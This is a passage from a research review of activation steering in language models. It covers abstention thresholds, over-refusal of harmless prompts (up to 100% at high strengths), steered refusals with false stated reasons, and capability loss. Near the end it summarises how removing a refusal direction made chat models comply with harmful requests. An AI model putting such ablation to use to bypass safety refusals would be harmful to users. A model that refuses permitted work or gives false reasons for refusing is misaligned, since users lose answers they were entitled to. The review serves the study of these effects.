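where N is the number of examples and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98.

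The fit is close, but Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many prompts. An average can move smoothly while individual questions move by very different amounts, so the result supports an equal shift only on average. The relation also broke down at large steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a simplified model of a network. In that model, steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM), where M depends on the token but not on the prompt, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

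### Testing the account on error rates

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, provides a way to test whether steering moved a threshold or changed how well a model tells two cases apart. Let H be the share of answerable questions that the model answers and F the false answer rate. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two groups. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to their midpoint, and a positive value means the model is biased toward refusing. In the worked example, the shift of −0.5 leaves d′ at 1.25 and raises c from −0.025 to 0.475.

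Applying the same formulas to Nguyen and colleagues' average error rates for amplification gives a d′ of 1.00 for the unmodified models, 1.07 with the abstention-promoting components tripled, and 1.01 with the commitment-promoting components tripled. These values are very close to the constant d′ expected if amplification only moves the threshold, although averages over ten models can hide differences between models.

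Removing the abstention-promoting components had a similar effect. It changed 17.1% of questions, mostly borderline ones, from abstention to an answer, while the AUROC fell by only 0.03. However, another 7.8% changed from an answer to abstention. An equal shift across all questions can't move them in both directions, so it describes the overall effect better than the effect on individual questions.

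In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test on a related decision, whether a model should act. They derived a steering direction from five models' yes-or-no answers to questions about physical tools, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. They then added it while the models worked through 600 examples from When2Call, a benchmark in which only half the requests need a software tool. Here, a negative c means a model calls tools too readily.

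| | Share of tool calls | Criterion c | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 24% → 29% | 0.78 → 0.59 | +0.2 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 37% → 55% | 0.39 → −0.13 | −3.2 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47% → 50% | 0.10 → 0.01 | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 56% → 60% | −0.18 → −0.32 | −2.2 points |
| Phi-4 | 57% → 59% | −0.30 → −0.33 | −3.8 points |

Every model called tools more often, but accuracy improved only slightly at most. The table is weaker evidence than it looks because Dong and colleagues considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. The shift in Qwen3.5 and Phi-4 was also too small or unstable to provide much evidence.

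Two further experiments are more convincing. In the first, Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate their own steered copies, which put the effect of steering into the weights. On every benchmark they could score, the criterion moved toward acting, while AUROC changed by less than 0.02. In the second, they replaced steering with a constant added to the score of one answer token, such as "Yes". The constant did as well as steering in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. If the steering vector were more selective than a constant, it should have done better than the constant more often.

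Accuracy depended on where the threshold started. Steering toward action lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of example, in 12 of 25 combinations. When Dong and colleagues used fifty labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the sign and strength of the steering, only one combination got worse. Anyone steering toward abstention could make the same choices using a small sample of real user questions, though the sample would need to contain a realistic share of answerable ones.

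*AgentAbstain* (2026) applies the same analysis to AI agents that should decline some tasks. Although calling a tool differs from knowing a fact, six models with downloadable weights had sensitivities (d′) between 1.27 and 1.44, close to the 1.25 in the worked example. Both sensitivity and criterion varied across all the models compared, so a model that abstains too rarely may have a badly placed threshold, poor discrimination, or both.

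Steering can improve a benchmark score while making discrimination worse. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), an experiment with a model that rates building damage, adding a "fear" direction lowered the model's threshold, c, from 1.35 to −0.16 and its discrimination, d′, from 1.52 to 1.03. The unsteered model had rarely given the most serious rating, "Red", although 37 of the 65 test cases should have received it, so lowering the threshold raised macro-F1, an average score over the damage classes, by 0.17.

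### Eleven directions with one trade-off

If steering mainly moves a threshold, many different directions should produce the same trade-off, perhaps at different strengths. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 directions in each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each direction was the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 prompts of a kind it should decline and on 32 harmless prompts. The kinds it should decline included hate speech and help with crimes, but also incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities.

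They tested every direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Over-refusal in this experiment therefore means refusing a harmless request, and the test contained no questions chosen to expose missing knowledge. These are the ranges across the 11 directions in Gemma 2 9B:

| Steering strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| α = 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% |
| α = 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% |
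| α = 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% |
| α = 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% |

Above α = 10, refusals of harmful prompts could rise little further, and nearly all of the extra refusals were of harmless prompts. The wide range at α = 30 mostly reflects differences in how strongly the directions act, rather than in how selective they are. At α = 30, the direction for help with crimes led the model to refuse 98% of the harmful prompts and 66% of the harmless ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced almost the same rates, 100% and 66%, at α = 60.

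The choice of direction did change the wording of refusals. When Joad and colleagues used the direction for unsupported tasks, all of Gemma's refusals cited a lack of ability, even when the prompt asked for help with something harmful. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of the refusals treated a clear prompt as unclear. The stated reason for a steered refusal can thus come from the vector rather than the question, so a steered "I don't know" is poor evidence that the model lacks the answer.

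These 11 directions aren't independent tests. Ten of them used the same pool of harmless prompts, so they would be somewhat similar anyway. Most pairs had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas random directions in a space of this size would have similarities close to 0. The directions may trace the same trade-off because the model responds mostly to the part they share.

The baseline is also doubtful. Joad and colleagues state that the unsteered models refuse exactly half of each group, because they chose the prompts that way, but they measured refusal rates of 44% and 26% for Llama at zero strength. If the 50% baseline were true of Gemma, weak steering would have increased refusals of harmful prompts and reduced refusals of harmless ones, and no equal shift can do both. Comparisons between different steering strengths are more reliable, and they fit the threshold account well.

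### Abstention as a side effect

Steering designed for another purpose can push a model toward abstention. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) used BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people from different social groups, to study steering against social stereotypes. The right answer to BBQ's ambiguous items is "unknown", because the context doesn't settle the question. In its disambiguated items, the context gives the answer, so "unknown" is a false abstention.

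They computed a difference-in-means direction d from stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers, and applied the edit

x_new = x − α(x·d)d

Steering subtracts α times the activation's component along the direction d. Setting α = 1 removes that component. The main setting, α = 8 in layer 18 of Qwen2.5 7B, reverses the component and makes it seven times as large.

In six categories, the edit changed the model's choice to "unknown" on 23.1% of the ambiguous items and 20.8% of the disambiguated ones. In the religion category, the figures were 79.6% and 83.2%, and accuracy on the disambiguated items fell from 48.4% to 8.4%. The edit therefore made the model switch to abstaining about as often when abstaining was wrong as when it was right.

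The usual bias score hid much of this. For ambiguous items it is

score = (share of items answered) × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

BBQ's bias score for ambiguous items moves closer to zero when a model answers less often, even if its remaining answers are as biased as before. This score fell in all 11 categories, while the score for disambiguated items, which counts only the questions the model answers, fell in 8.

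The size of the edit depends on x·d, so it varies from question to question, yet it was about as unselective as an equal shift. To be selective, an edit has to push answerable and unanswerable questions differently, and variation along a stereotype direction gives no reason to expect that. Qwen also got fewer than half of the disambiguated items right before the edit. If its scores for the two kinds of item overlapped almost completely, even an equal shift would have moved about the same share of each.

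Li, Song and colleagues describe this setting as a stress test. The change in how often the model answered accounted for more than half of the change in the stereotype rate in only 17% of the 99 configurations. Llama 3.2 3B showed almost no shift toward "unknown". The models chose among fixed options, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would abstain in their own words.

Li, Song and colleagues avoided most of the damage by using a different direction. They calculated how each answer option's score responds to small changes in the activation, and used these gradients to find a direction that shifts the preference between the two groups but leaves the score of "unknown" unchanged to a first approximation. On held-out question templates from all 11 categories, the original direction raised the share of "unknown" choices by 7.1 percentage points, while the new one lowered it by 0.5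 points. Accuracy on disambiguated items was 48.3% with no edit, 45.8% with the original direction and 49.3% with the new one.

Other directions built from the same gradients worked about as well, so the explicit constraint on "unknown" may not have mattered. In Llama 3.2 3B, where there was little to fix, the new direction made the stereotype preference slightly worse. Still, the Qwen result shows that a difference in means can include an unwanted push toward abstention that a more carefully chosen direction leaves out.

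### Perfect detection and a 15-degree rotation

Experiments with invented names provide the best evidence that a much better trade-off is possible. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* tested Gemma 2 2B on 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onward, a probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities. Its activations contained the information needed to choose almost perfectly between answering and refusing, but that information had little influence on the choice.

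Galeone and colleagues compared a direction for detecting invented entities with one for refusing. They built both from the vectors that turn the final residual stream into token scores. The detection direction is the average vector for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" minus the average for confident ones such as "The" or "Paris". The refusal direction contrasts words such as "No" and "cannot" with words such as "Yes" and "is". The two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.12 and an angle of about 83 degrees.

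This helps explain why detection doesn't lead to control. Moving an activation along one of two perpendicular directions leaves its position along the other unchanged. A difference-in-means direction also separated real from invented entities perfectly, but it was even less help because adding it made the model refuse less and invent more.

Galeone and colleagues then combined the two directions:

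d_rot = cos θ · d_detect + sin θ · d_refuse⊥

d_refuse⊥ is the part of the refusal direction that is perpendicular to the detection direction. At θ = 15 degrees, the mixture contains 0.97 of the detection direction and 0.26 of d_refuse⊥. The mixture was tested on 115 new questions, which included subtle fakes, such as the plausible but invented Treaty of Valmora, and obvious fakes with names that sound made up.

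| | No edit | α = 10 | α = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle fakes refused (30 questions) | 13% | 33% | 60% |
| Obvious fakes refused (30 questions) | 40% | 57% | 73% |
| Real questions falsely refused (55 questions) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At α = 15, the false answer rate on subtle fakes fell by 47 points, with one added false abstention. At those rates, steering would prevent 47 made-up answers and lose about 16 good ones across the 1,000 questions in the worked example, far better than preventing 14 and losing 164.

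The sample is too small to rely on that estimate. One false refusal in 55 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, which would mean about 90 lost answers. The real questions were also fairly easy, with 25 of them about as easy as naming the capital of France. False refusals are more likely on questions about obscure but real things, such as a minor treaty, but 20 obscure questions are too few to measure how much more likely.

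The experiment also doesn't show that the edit is selective, since the added vector is the same for every question. With bell curves like those in the worked example, a shift of about −1.4 would explain the change for subtle fakes, and a shift of about −0.9 would explain the change for obvious ones. With 30 questions in each group, one common shift could plausibly have produced both changes. The real questions would hardly change if they started around 3.5 points above the threshold. On this reading, the rotation moved a threshold in a test where real and fake questions were already far apart.

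The angle of 15 degrees probably isn't special either. Galeone and colleagues chose it after a trial with 20 invented and 20 real entities. At every angle from 0 to 90 degrees, the model refused 80% to 90% of questions about the invented entities, compared with 60% without the edit. The pure detection direction reached 85% and the pure refusal direction 80%, so the differences amount to one or two questions.

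The effect didn't carry over to every model. Steering raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's refusal rate on invented entities from 40% to 93%, with no false refusals among 15 real ones, but it had little effect on Gemma 2 9B. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in both models, and also in Llama 3.2 1B, which refused every invented entity without steering. The angle between the directions therefore doesn't predict whether steering will work.

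### When questions shift by different amounts

An edit in a middle layer passes through many later steps that respond differently to different activations. For a small edit, the change in a question's score is approximately

change in Δ ≈ α · g(x)·d

where g(x) is the gradient of the score, which measures how sensitive the score is to each number in the activation. If the rest of the network were linear, g would be the same for every question and so would the shift. In a real network it depends on x. Attention weights change with the content, and units in the MLPs may respond to one question and stay inactive on another. Normalisation in these layers also makes the same vector count for more when the original activation is short.

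In practice, steering shifts different questions by different amounts. In Gadgil and colleagues' tests on TruthfulQA, the same truthfulness vector moved about a third of the questions in the wrong direction. But unequal shifts help only if they are related to whether a question is answerable. The next table varies the shift in the worked example, where 900 of the 1,000 questions are answerable.

| Shift in scores | AUROC | Made-up answers prevented | Answers lost |
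|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 on every question | 0.81 | 14 | 164 |
| −0.5 on average, varying at random with a standard deviation of 0.5 | 0.79 | 11 | 170 |
| −0.8 on unanswerable questions, −0.2 on answerable ones | 0.90 | 19 | 62 |
| −0.5 on unanswerable questions only | 0.89 | 14 | 0 |

Random variation makes both results slightly worse because it adds noise to the ranking, which may partly explain why discrimination fell in the building-damage experiment. In the third row, the push is four times as strong on unanswerable questions, but the edit still loses about three answers for each made-up answer it prevents, because answerable questions are much more common.

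A fixed vector could produce the pattern in the third row if later layers responded to it more strongly on unanswerable questions. The usual methods aren't designed to find such a vector, and Lavi and colleagues' selection rule even rewarded abstention on answerable questions. A better rule would score each candidate by how much more it increases abstention on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. This rule might select a weaker direction that mostly leaves answerable questions alone over the most powerful one.

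To get close to the last row, the edit probably has to change with the question, for instance by adding the vector only when a probe indicates that the model lacks the answer. The probe and the vector can use different directions, so it doesn't matter that the two directions are nearly perpendicular in Gemma. With this kind of edit, false abstentions depend mainly on how often the probe is wrong about answerable questions.

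## What steering does to free-form text and general ability

Besides making a model decline questions it could have answered, steering can damage the answers the model still gives, which is harder for users to notice. It can turn right answers into wrong ones, and at higher strengths it can make the text incoherent. The false abstention rate doesn't count either failure, and multiple-choice tests, which supply much of the evidence for steering, can miss both.

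### Choosing an answer and writing one

In a two-option test, the prompt contains both answers, and researchers compare the scores z that the model gives them:

P(true option) = exp(z_true) / (exp(z_true) + exp(z_false))

A test that compares only the listed answers leaves out everything else the model might have written. Suppose a user asks when a certain bridge opened. The model gives 2% of its probability to the right year, 3% to one particular wrong year and 95% to other years. If a test offers only the first two, the right year's share of their combined probability is 2/5, or 40%. An edit that doubles the right year's probability to 4% raises this share to 4/7, or 57%, and the model now picks the right option. But a user who asks the question without giving options will still get a wrong year about 96% of the time.

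The number of edits differs too. A choice between options depends on a single token, whereas most steering methods add the vector again at every new token of a written answer. Earlier edits persist in the stored states of earlier tokens, and any odd word that the model writes becomes part of the text it continues from. If the edit had a 0.5% chance of spoiling the text at each token, a one-token answer would survive 99.5% of the time and a 200-token answer only 37% of the time. (Real errors aren't independent, and a model can sometimes recover from one, so the figures only illustrate how quickly a small risk grows.)

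In Torop and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, the edit with the highest accuracy on two-option questions also produced false answers most often in open-ended text.

### A budget for lost ability

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measured how strongly one can steer a model before it loses too much general ability. It used contrastive activation addition on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and covered seven behaviours, including hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes).

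For each model and behaviour, Raj first chose the layer where steering had the largest effect. The strength α then had to respect a budget on three benchmarks of general ability: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). For each benchmark, let L(α) be the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in accuracy. A strength was allowed if

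min L(α) ≥ −ε

where the minimum is over the three benchmarks and the budget ε was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Among the allowed strengths, Raj took the one that changed the behaviour most. The largest change available within each budget forms what the paper calls the behaviour-capability frontier. Raj then fixed the settings and tested them on new questions, with no further adjustment.

Steering shifted answers toward the intended option by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on new ones. Random vectors of the same length, and vectors built from shuffled labels, had almost no effect. The limits on lost ability were less reliable on new data. The test covered 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction of steering, and a setting passed only if it shifted the behaviour and stayed within its limit on new data.

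| Budget | Combinations with any steering | Of these, passed on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The 1-point budget is harsh partly for statistical reasons, as Raj acknowledges. An edit that changes the outcome on 5% of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse, has no net effect, but it fails because the lower end of the interval is about −1.1 points. In the 3-point row, which is a fairer guide, more than a quarter of the settings failed.

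A more serious limitation is that all three protected benchmarks are multiple-choice. Raj also tested the 3-point settings on GSM8K, a set of school math problems where the model writes out a solution. Accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average, more than three times the budget. However, the test used only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 settings.

Steering raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, by an average of 6.6% on ordinary Wikipedia text. Each token got about 6% less probability, which makes a 100-token passage roughly 600 times less likely. Larger edits raised perplexity more, with a rank correlation of 0.82. These figures cover all seven behaviours, so the hallucination vector alone may do better or worse.

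### The hallucination vector in written answers

Raj built the hallucination vector from 900 questions with two answers each. One answer makes up information or accepts a false premise, and the other gives the facts or rejects the premise. Adding the vector should therefore increase hallucination, and subtracting the vector should reduce it.

Steering mostly helped when the model only had to choose between two answers. On 150 TruthfulQA questions that Raj had not used to build or tune the vector, subtracting the vector raised the probability of the true answer by 9.2 points in Llama 2, 5.1 in Mistral and 4.2 in Llama 3.1. In Qwen2.5 the probability fell by 1.8 points, which may be due to chance.

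Each model then wrote answers to 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored every answer from 0 to 4 without knowing which model or setting had produced it. For hallucination, a higher score means more fabrication or readier acceptance of a false premise. These are the averages over the four models:

| | Vector subtracted | No edit | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
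| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |

Subtracting the hallucination vector, which is meant to reduce made-up answers, raised the score about as much as adding it did. With around 90 answers in each column, the rise of 0.22 may be partly noise, so it is not enough to conclude that subtracting the vector makes written answers worse. But the written answers show no sign of the improvement that the two-option test suggested.

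The sycophancy row makes it unlikely that the method fails in free text in general. One plausible reason for the difference is that a model can express agreement in almost any words, while a factual answer needs particular words that a fixed vector doesn't contain.

The scale also measures more than confabulation. One prompt asks in which Western countries people have shorter paid vacations than in the US. In an example Raj picked for its contrast, Llama 3.1 disputed the premise when the vector was subtracted, and named the UK, Australia and New Zealand when it was added. A score for answers like these mixes invention with failure to contradict the user. Raj also did not check the scores against human ratings. When Li and colleagues did so for ITI, their automatic judge slightly overestimated how often answers were true and underestimated how often they were informative.

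Raj reran every reply that hit the first length limit, allowing 4,096 tokens, but in 12 of the 288 sets of three matched replies, one reply still reached the limit. Raj removed these sets before scoring, so the averages in the table cover only the prompts on which every reply ended. All 12 sets came from Llama 3.1, seven with the refusal vector subtracted (29% of the prompts in that setting) and five with the hallucination vector added (21%). The steering strengths used in these sets had all met the 3-point budget when Raj chose them.

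### Wrong answers that stayed wrong

The hallucination vector may fail in written answers because it comes from the wrong contrast. A more direct approach is to take the difference between a model's activations before its own right and wrong answers, and steer toward the right ones. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Detection Without Correction* on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, using 500 TriviaQA questions.

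They added the difference-in-means vector at the last token of the prompt, in the layer where a probe had best separated right from wrong answers. They tried six strengths on each of the seven models, from −3 to +3 standard deviations of the activations in that layer. The models had given around 2,500 wrong answers in total, and steering corrected none of them at any strength.

This experiment supports only limited conclusions. The edit acted at one layer and one position, whereas ITI acts on 48 attention heads at every new token. Six of the seven models were old GPT-2 and Pythia models with no chat training, and they probably made many of their errors because they had never learned the relevant facts. GPT-2 Small, for example, got only 13% of the questions right. The probes' signal was also weak, with best AUROCs ranging from 0.58 to 0.73.

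Finding exactly zero corrections is also a little suspicious. Roy and colleagues repeated the test with random sampling, in which the model doesn't always take the likeliest token, and again found none. Sampling alone should sometimes turn a wrong answer into a right one, especially in Qwen2.5 7B, which answered more than 60% of the questions correctly. They don't report how often the steered answers differed in any way from the originals, so the edit may have been too weak to change much, or the steering or scoring may have been faulty.

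They counted only corrections, so if steering had changed a wrong date to "I don't know", the answer would have counted as uncorrected. The result is therefore evidence against using such a vector to correct answers, but not much evidence for or against using one to withhold them.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, found a similar gap with a much stronger signal. They trained a model with 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle in which it combines six numbers step by step to reach a target, and backtracks when it reaches a dead end. A computer can check at every step whether the target is still reachable, so the researchers always knew whether the model could still solve the puzzle from where it was. By the end of a solution, a probe on the activations predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be correct.

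Steering on that information didn't help consistently. When the researchers edited the attention heads, no setting corrected more than 5 of 256 test problems. A difference-in-means vector corrected 5 but spoiled 4, and the probe's weights, applied to all 22 heads, corrected 3 but spoiled 7.

The researchers also trained a vector directly to make a correct final answer more probable. It corrected the answers to 5 problems and spoiled the answers to 3, a difference that could easily be chance. In training, the vector only had to raise the probability of an answer that the researchers supplied, which is like rating a given option. In the test, the model had to produce its own solution, and the advantage mostly disappeared.

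Nwadike and colleagues also tested repeated edits, comparing one edit before the first step, an edit before every step, and additional edits after the numbers were updated. More frequent steering changed more answers but mainly increased the number that became worse. A small arithmetic model has little in common with a chatbot that lacks a fact, but few other experiments vary the number of edits so directly.

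### How the text breaks down

Strong steering tends to damage text in recognisable ways, such as the repetition that Itai and colleagues saw in Qwen3-4B. The simplified model from *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, in which steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM), suggests why. For two possible next tokens a and b,

new P(a)/P(b) = old P(a)/P(b) × exp(α(M_a − M_b))

Only the old ratio, not the exponential, depends on the text so far. At small α, the most likely token still depends on the context. At large α, the exponential outweighs almost anything in the context, so the few tokens with the largest M are the most likely at every position and the model repeats itself.

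The replies from Llama 3.1 that never ended could have the same cause, although Raj didn't investigate this. A reply stops when the model outputs a special end token, and steering changes the odds of that token like those of any other. If the model has a 90% chance of stopping at a natural endpoint and the vector divides the odds of the end token by 150, the chance falls to about 6%, so the model will probably keep writing.

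Milder steering can leave text grammatical but off topic. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified an SAE latent for Western philosophy in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The model brought philosophy into replies to unrelated prompts. It also made up facts, in one reply crediting Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

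Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured this kind of damage for 23 methods, including prompting and retraining as well as steering. The model had to work an assigned concept into its reply to an ordinary instruction. GPT-4o-mini scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept, its relevance to the instruction, and its fluency. The table shows changes from the unsteered Gemma 2 2B for three of the methods. "Prompt" is a short instruction, and A-PSR is a trained method that adjusts the strength of the edit at each token.

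| | Concept expressed | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The difference in means, the usual method for building abstention directions, expressed the concept about a third as strongly as the prompt did and reduced fluency far more. The "other languages" columns are averages for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish instructions. The concept was expressed equally well in those languages, but the damage more than doubled. Testing an edit in the language used to build the vector can therefore make it look safer than it is.

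Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt also had worse side effects overall. Some of the lost relevance is due to the task, since a reply that has to mention an unrelated concept will drift off topic. An edit that makes a model abstain need not have that problem. The task is less likely to explain the lost fluency.

### States that no prompt produces

Steering can also put a model into internal states that no text input would produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a precise version of this claim.

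The simplest case needs only counting. A vocabulary is finite and so is the length of a prompt, which means that a model can receive only a finite, though enormous, number of prompts. Each produces one activation at a given layer and position. Let r be the activation from one prompt and r′ the activation from another. Steering moves r exactly onto r′ only if

αd = r′ − r

The right-hand side contains finitely many differences, so a vector drawn at random from a continuous range matches one of them with probability zero.

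Researchers compute real steering vectors from the model's own activations, so the vectors aren't random. For these vectors, Mishra and colleagues treat the mismatch ‖r + αd − r′‖² as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with probability zero. Finding one choice of weights with a nonzero mismatch rules out the first case. The proof covers difference-in-means vectors built from at least two inputs on each side. (With one input on each side, d is r_A − r_B, and adding it to r_B gives exactly r_A.) Even if someone designs a vector to reach another prompt's state at one token, the states will almost surely differ at the next.

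To illustrate the theorem, the researchers tried to recover prompts from activations in three small chat models, using one steering vector for refusal and one for an "evil" persona. Their search tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until one reproduces the activation. It recovered the original prompts from unedited activations, but found no match for steered ones, even for the first token, in any of the models. When the researchers instead accepted the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model gave it an unsteered reply.

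The theorem holds for a tiny α as well as a huge one, yet weak edits often leave the text intact, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why text breaks down. Whether it does probably depends on how far the edited state lies from any natural one, a question Mishra and colleagues leave for later work. During training, the later layers only process states that come from real text, so training doesn't directly constrain how they handle other states. If an edited state is close to a natural one, they are likely to respond to both in much the same way. But the published edit to Gemma 2 2B pushed the unknown-entity latent far beyond its natural range, where there is little reason to expect sensible behaviour.

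### Right answers lost on ordinary benchmarks

Text can remain fluent and on topic while its content gets worse. O'Brien and colleagues found this when they steered Phi-3 Mini toward refusing harmful requests. They chose an SAE latent that was active while the model declined to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, and held it at a fixed high value. The model refused more harmful requests, but its accuracy fell on three benchmarks unrelated to such requests.

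| | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Latent held at 10 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Latent held at 12 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |
| Written instruction to consider safety | 68.0 | 67.2 | 83.5 |

The steered model kept answering benchmark questions but got more of them wrong. O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals among its answers and found none. The threshold account of steering doesn't predict this, because under that account a lost correct answer becomes an abstention. Here the false abstention rate would have stayed at zero while MMLU accuracy fell by 33 points. For a user, these errors are worse than an unnecessary "I don't know", because nothing in the reply reveals them.

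Some of the MMLU loss may reflect a bias toward one letter rather than missing knowledge, since the steered model picked option C much more often than any other. That bias can't explain the even larger drop in accuracy on GSM8K, which isn't multiple choice. Accuracy fell in mathematics as well as in grim or sensitive subjects, where questions might resemble harmful requests.

The damage doesn't seem limited to this latent or this model. Holding the philosophy latent at a high value could lower accuracy even more than steering refusal did. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering toward refusal lowered MMLU from 68.0% to 59.1% and GSM8K from 78.9% to 60.7%. O'Brien and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism. They add back the part of the activation that their SAE fails to reconstruct, so poor reconstruction is an unlikely cause.

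*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in one model family. It reports that steering with features changed the target behaviour but reduced accuracy and coherence. A simple prompt changed the behaviour less but kept performance at the level of the unmodified model.

These numbers come from steering a refusal latent, not an "I don't know" direction, so they don't carry over directly to steering against confabulation. They do show that tests of steering toward abstention should count abstentions and also check the accuracy of the answers the model still gives, including multi-step answers. Weaker edits can be much less harmful. Yang and colleagues found that some low-strength edits slightly improved scores unrelated to the target concept, and that reversing the vector removed the improvement or turned it into a decline.

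### Long answers

Few researchers have tested whether steering reduces made-up facts in long answers, which can each contain dozens of them. *FActScore* (2023) introduced a suitable measure, which splits a biography written by a model into single facts and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports.

*DHI* (2026) uses this measure to compare several methods for making models more factual, with ITI as a baseline for a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The last two rows of the table combine the paper's figures.

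| | No edit | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that got a biography | 37.5% | 41.9% |
| Facts per biography | 45.7 | 40.8 |
| Facts supported by Wikipedia | 63.8% | 62.4% |
| Supported facts per 100 requests | about 1,090 | about 1,070 |
| Unsupported facts per 100 requests | about 620 | about 640 |

With ITI, the model wrote slightly more biographies, each a little shorter and slightly less accurate. The total number of unsupported facts hardly changed. These differences are small and come from a single model, so ITI appears to have made no useful difference to biographies, despite its large gains on TruthfulQA. The model's base version wrote a biography for every request, and Wikipedia supported only 23.6% of the facts. Chat training therefore changed the response rate and accuracy far more than steering did, at least partly by teaching the model to decline requests about unfamiliar people.

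Brzezinka's questions about athletes provide little evidence about how steering affects long answers. Steering Gemma 4 toward "unfamiliar" produced no garbled text, but at the highest strength the model simply declined the questions about well-known athletes, and a short refusal contains few tokens that steering could garble.

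## Side effects on safety refusals

Models often use the same words, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", when they lack the knowledge to answer and when they refuse a request on safety grounds. If the two behaviours also share internal mechanisms, steering a model to abstain more might make it refuse harmless requests, and steering it to abstain less, to recover lost answers, might make it help with harmful ones.

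Most work on this question builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which computed a difference-in-means direction from harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction at every layer and token position made chat models comply with many harmful requests that they had almost always refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Later researchers compared this direction with directions for abstention, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

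### Evidence that they are separate

In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan computed both directions in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine similarity between them averaged 0.049 and never exceeded 0.183. In the layers with the strongest safety direction, the similarity was −0.039 in Qwen3-8B and 0.123 in Gemma 2 9B.

Aaliyan then removed the safety direction from Llama. Safety refusals fell from 98% to 16%, while abstention rose from 82% to 88%, a change that could be due to chance. Abstention in this model therefore doesn't depend on the safety direction. The opposite test, removing the abstention direction, is more relevant to reducing false abstentions, but its effect was too weak to show whether weakening abstention would also weaken safety refusals.

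Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied problems that break a formal rule, such as asking for the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined. They looked for a direction that separates impossible problems in mathematics and code from solvable ones in 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They first removed the 100 main directions along which the solvable problems vary, to reduce the effect of topic and format. The remaining difference in means detected impossible problems with an average AUROC of 0.94, and its cosine similarity with the safety direction averaged only 0.087.

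The direction for recognising that a problem is impossible may differ from the one that makes a model object to it. Du and Hu therefore built another direction by comparing impossible problems that a model objected to with those it answered anyway. This direction was also nearly perpendicular to the safety direction, with a cosine of 0.08.

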